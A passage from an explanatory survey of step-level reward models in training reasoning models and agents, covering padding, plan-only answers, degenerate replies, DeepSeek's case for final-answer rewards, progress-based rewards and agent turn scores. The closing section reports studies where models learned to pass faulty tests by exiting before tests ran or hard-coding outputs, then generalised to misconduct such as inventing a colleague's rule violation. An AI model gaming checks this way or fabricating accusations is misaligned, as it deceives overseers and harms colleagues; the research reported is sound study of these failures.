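A step before the last is rewarded for scoring higher than the one after it. The training method credits each step with its own reward and all the rewards that follow. The step rewards add up to s₂ from the second step on, and to s₃ from the third, so each step before the last is credited with exactly its own score, plus the reward for the final answer.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third repair, which scores the whole solution by its weakest step. The table applies all three repairs to the example, with a threshold of 0.8 for the cap. Each total includes the 5 points for a correct answer.

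| How step scores count | Short, correct | Short, wrong | Padded, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added up | 8.6 | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| Capped | 5.0 | −0.8 | −24.8 |
| Change between steps | 5.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weakest step | 5.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Only the change in score between steps cancels as potential-based shaping does, though not exactly. Shaping leaves a constant that the agent can't influence, but here the first step's score remains, and the model can influence it because it writes that step. The model can gain at most 1 point this way, compared with 5 for a correct answer.

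The cap and the weakest-step rule limit the reward a solution can receive, but neither gives the model an incentive to write any steps. An empty solution loses nothing under the cap, so only the final-answer reward encourages the model to attempt the problem.

Gao and colleagues tested the first two repairs on the same small model:

| Training reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
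| Final answer only | 30.6% |
| Final answer and step scores, added up | 11.2% |
| Final answer and step scores, capped | 30.3% |
| Final answer and change between steps | 30.7% |
| Final answer and both repairs | 31.4% |

The repairs removed the harm, but the step scores then added little. Gao and colleagues compared training with both repairs to training on final answers alone for six models. When the models always wrote the most likely next word, the difference in MATH accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.4 percentage points to a gain of 0.9. When they chose words with some randomness, all six gained between 0.4 and 1.8 points.

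### Planning without solving

Cheng and colleagues used a process reward model that could give wrong steps negative scores, so adding filler did not always raise a model's reward. But summing the scores led the model to describe how to solve a problem without solving it. Given an expression with three angles to compute, it listed seven steps, such as choosing suitable identities and combining the results, and never put in a number. Plans seldom contain the errors that a process reward model can penalize, which are common in calculations.

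The weakest-step rule changes which steps are penalised. Cheng and colleagues show a solution from training with three planning steps and six solution steps, some of which were wrong. Adding up the scores made the planning steps more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely, so the model moved towards writing only plans. Under the weakest-step rule, all nine steps became less likely, and the probability of the first wrong step fell the most.

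They trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy of one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on five sets of competition problems.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5% |
| Step scores, added up | about 30% |
| Final answer only | 48.3% |
| Weakest step only | 49.3% |
| Weakest step, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

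When the step scores were added up, training collapsed after 25 updates, and the accuracy in the table is from update 80. The weakest-step rule did about as well as training on final answers, without using any known answers in the reward. It reached a given accuracy on one of the test sets in about 30% as many updates.

Most of the combined method's 5-point lead over final answers comes from one set of 40 problems, on which the combined method solved nine more. It also led for the other two models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points, so the gain is probably real but smaller than 5 points.

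The weakest-step rule delayed the problem but did not prevent it. After about 270 updates, models trained on step scores alone began to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or not to reply at all. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point. A polite opening contains no error, so it scores well, and if nothing follows, it is also the weakest step, so the whole response gets that high score. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on step scores alone. The 49.3% in the table comes from the best version saved during training, and identifying that version requires some known answers.

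Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems prevented these empty replies. In one run with the step scores doubled, however, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer check passed them, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried giving no reward to solutions that a program identified as repetitive. This rule failed much like the ones against particular ways of falling over, because the model learned to repeat itself in slightly different words, which the program did not detect.

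### DeepSeek's case for final answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI on its reasoning model, explains why the company avoided scoring individual reasoning steps. For the first version, R1-Zero, the company rewarded correct answers to problems in mathematics, programming and logic, along with a simple format that separated the reasoning from the answer. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also wrote longer solutions and started checking its work and trying other approaches, although the company did not reward these habits directly.

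The report lists three problems that DeepSeek had with process reward models:

- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be too poor, and people can't label enough steps by hand.
- A learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", the usual name in this field for specification gaming. Retraining the reward model to keep up costs computing power and complicates the process.

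DeepSeek also suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. Nelson and colleagues gave a similar warning about writing the designer's own plan into the score. DeepSeek added that its failed attempts don't show that process reward models can't work. It found them good at ranking finished solutions, but thought their benefit in training was too small to justify the extra computation.

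These reasons apply most strongly to a model like DeepSeek's, which started with a 15.6% success rate on AIME. If every problem had that success rate, at least one of 16 attempts would succeed about 93% of the time. Real problems vary in difficulty, but a model this good faces much less of a plateau than one that succeeds 1% of the time. When DeepSeek tried the same approach on two much smaller models, their AIME results did not improve meaningfully. DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero for 10,400 updates, so a rule that kept a process reward model usable for 270 updates would not have helped much.

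Final-answer rewards also require answers that a program can check, which tasks such as writing don't have. For these tasks, DeepSeek used learned reward models that scored whole responses. It used them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the final stage of training, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### Rewarding an improved chance of success

The strongest results in favour of step rewards come from defining a good step differently. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that a step's reward should be the change it makes to the chance of reaching the right answer. They estimate this chance by having another model, the prover, finish the solution many times. If the prover succeeds 20% of the time before a step and 50% after it, the reward is 0.3. A step that only restates the question gets a reward of about 0.

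Rewarding each step for the prover's chance of solving the problem, instead of for the change in that chance, brings back the padding problem. A strong prover can still solve the problem after a step that only restates the question, so that step gets a high score even though it contributes nothing. When Setlur and colleagues trained models this way with strong provers, the models only rephrased the question.

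Rewards based on changes in a prover's chance of success also depend on the choice of prover. A very strong prover succeeds from almost anywhere and a very weak one from almost nowhere, so a single step barely changes either one's chance of success. If the prover is the model in training, rewarding steps has the same effect as rewarding final answers alone. A useful prover succeeds after some of the model's steps and fails after others, and it can be weaker than the model. In the experiments, a prover with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) worked best for training both a model of that size and one with 9 billion.

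Both were versions of Google's Gemma. Adding these step rewards to the final-answer reward made them over 7% more accurate on MATH than using the final-answer reward alone. The smaller model needed only about a sixth of the training to reach a given accuracy, and the reduction was similar for the larger one. The trained models solved some problems that the original model had not solved in 256 attempts.

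Over a whole solution, the changes in the prover's chance of success add up to its final chance minus its starting chance. Setlur and colleagues note the connection with potential functions, but they credit each step only with its own change and not with later ones. This gives up the guarantee of potential-based shaping, but it makes a useful step at the start of a failed solution more likely, which helps the model explore. If each step were also credited with later changes, the sum would depend only on the outcome and the chance before the step, so the step rewards would add nothing to the final-answer reward.

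Setlur and colleagues agree with DeepSeek more than it first appears, since both found that models exploit a badly chosen step score. The two groups worked with models of very different sizes, and DeepSeek's report doesn't describe testing rewards for changes in the chance of success.

### Agents on long tasks

Language models increasingly work as agents that use tools over dozens of turns, so a single reward at the end has to account for many more decisions. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The agent learned four kinds of task: choosing shots, ordering them, cutting them to length, and adding sound and transitions. One language model scored each turn, and another helped score the results. The table shows averages over 81 test tasks.

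| Training reward | Score, out of 1 | Tool calls per task | Cut off before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.284 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Final result only | 0.413 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Final result and turn scores | 0.334 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Final result and turn scores, faded out | 0.447 | 100 | 6.2% |

When it received turn scores throughout, the agent looked at more frames and reasoned at greater length. These are sensible habits for an editor, but the agent kept gathering evidence until it used up its allowance and often delivered nothing. Late in training, the turn scores kept rising while the result scores fell.

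Adding up scores can't fully explain this. Zhao and colleagues compared each turn with the same-numbered turn in other attempts at the task and credited it only with its own score, so an extra turn earned nothing on average. More likely, the scoring model scored each inspection well on its own, while the harm from so many inspections appeared only at the end.

Their fix kept the turn scores at full strength for the first 20 of 50 updates, then faded them to zero over the next ten. This is close to the two-phase scoring that Nelson and colleagues recommend for robots. The agent still inspected the film but finished far more often. Almost all of the gain over rewarding only final results came from tasks that involved adding sound and transitions, where the score rose from 0.201 to 0.293. These tasks were by far the longest and had a greater mix of failed and successful turns, so a single reward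 for the whole attempt was least informative there. On the three shorter kinds of task, the two methods scored about the same on average, 0.568 and 0.559.

Zhao and colleagues chose when to fade the scores after seeing the first run fail, so someone with a new task might need a failed run before they can choose. They tested each trained agent four times, which measures the variation between tests but not between training runs.

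Other researchers have found ways to train agents using only final results. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that agents struggle with long tasks partly because of how people train them, not only because rewards are rare. Its method ensures that attempts at the same task differ enough in outcome to be informative, and limits how far training moves the agent from its earlier behaviour. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way on only 90 tasks reached the top of the leaderboard for AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps.

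Some newer step rewards avoid a learned scoring model. *HIPIF* (2026) only penalises steps that the agent's environment shows to be clearly wrong, partly to reduce reward hacking. As with Gao and colleagues' cap, the agent can't earn anything by taking more steps. *TRACE* (2026) estimates how much each tool call moved a search agent towards the answer, without human labels or a trained process reward model. Its agents started improving earlier and learned faster than agents trained without the turn rewards.

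The best choice may also depend on model size. *The Horizon Gap* describes a study in which smaller models benefited from staged rewards and extra exploration, while larger ones learned faster with simpler but still frequent rewards.

### Whether learned shortcuts spread

Unlike a creature that evolves only to fall over, a language model uses the same parameters for every task, so a shortcut learned on one could change how it behaves on others. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to behave badly elsewhere, for example by cooperating with malicious users.

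Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this in *Shallow Beliefs* with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would usually fail. The model could pass by stopping the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs directly into the code, and its instructions hinted at these tricks. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

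Jose and Stastny then measured misconduct in unrelated situations. In one, the model worked as an assistant at a trading firm and could invent a rule violation by a colleague to expand its own role. Models that had learned to cheat scored clearly higher on the combined measure of misconduct than before training. Models trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed showed no such rise.

Changing the instructions prevented most of the spread from cheating to other misconduct. In some runs, the model was told that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. These models still cheated, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. The likely explanation is that models learn to associate cheating with other bad behaviour from their pretraining text, so learning to cheat strengthens both unless the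 instructions permit cheating.

Jose and Stastny also tried to remove the association beforehand by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as useful and acceptable. The model's answers then became more favourable to reward hacking, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misconduct in individual runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not been trained on the documents. A model's statements about a shortcut are therefore a poor guide to how learning the shortcut will affect it.

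The size of the effect varies between experiments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated Anthropic's experiment at the UK AI Security Institute and found some spread from reward hacking to other misaligned behaviour. But according to Jose and Stastny, the repeat experiment showed no measurable benefit from the permissive instructions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes other work in which models trained on harmless examples of reward hacking also exploited new kinds of reward, and in some cases behaved harmfully in unrelated ways.

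These experiments used deliberate loopholes in tests, not step scores. Padding a solution breaks no rule and is more like ordinary long-windedness than cheating, so it may be less likely to lead to dishonest behaviour. A model that learns to pad could still write too much on unrelated tasks, and comparing it on those tasks with a model that doesn't pad would show whether it does.
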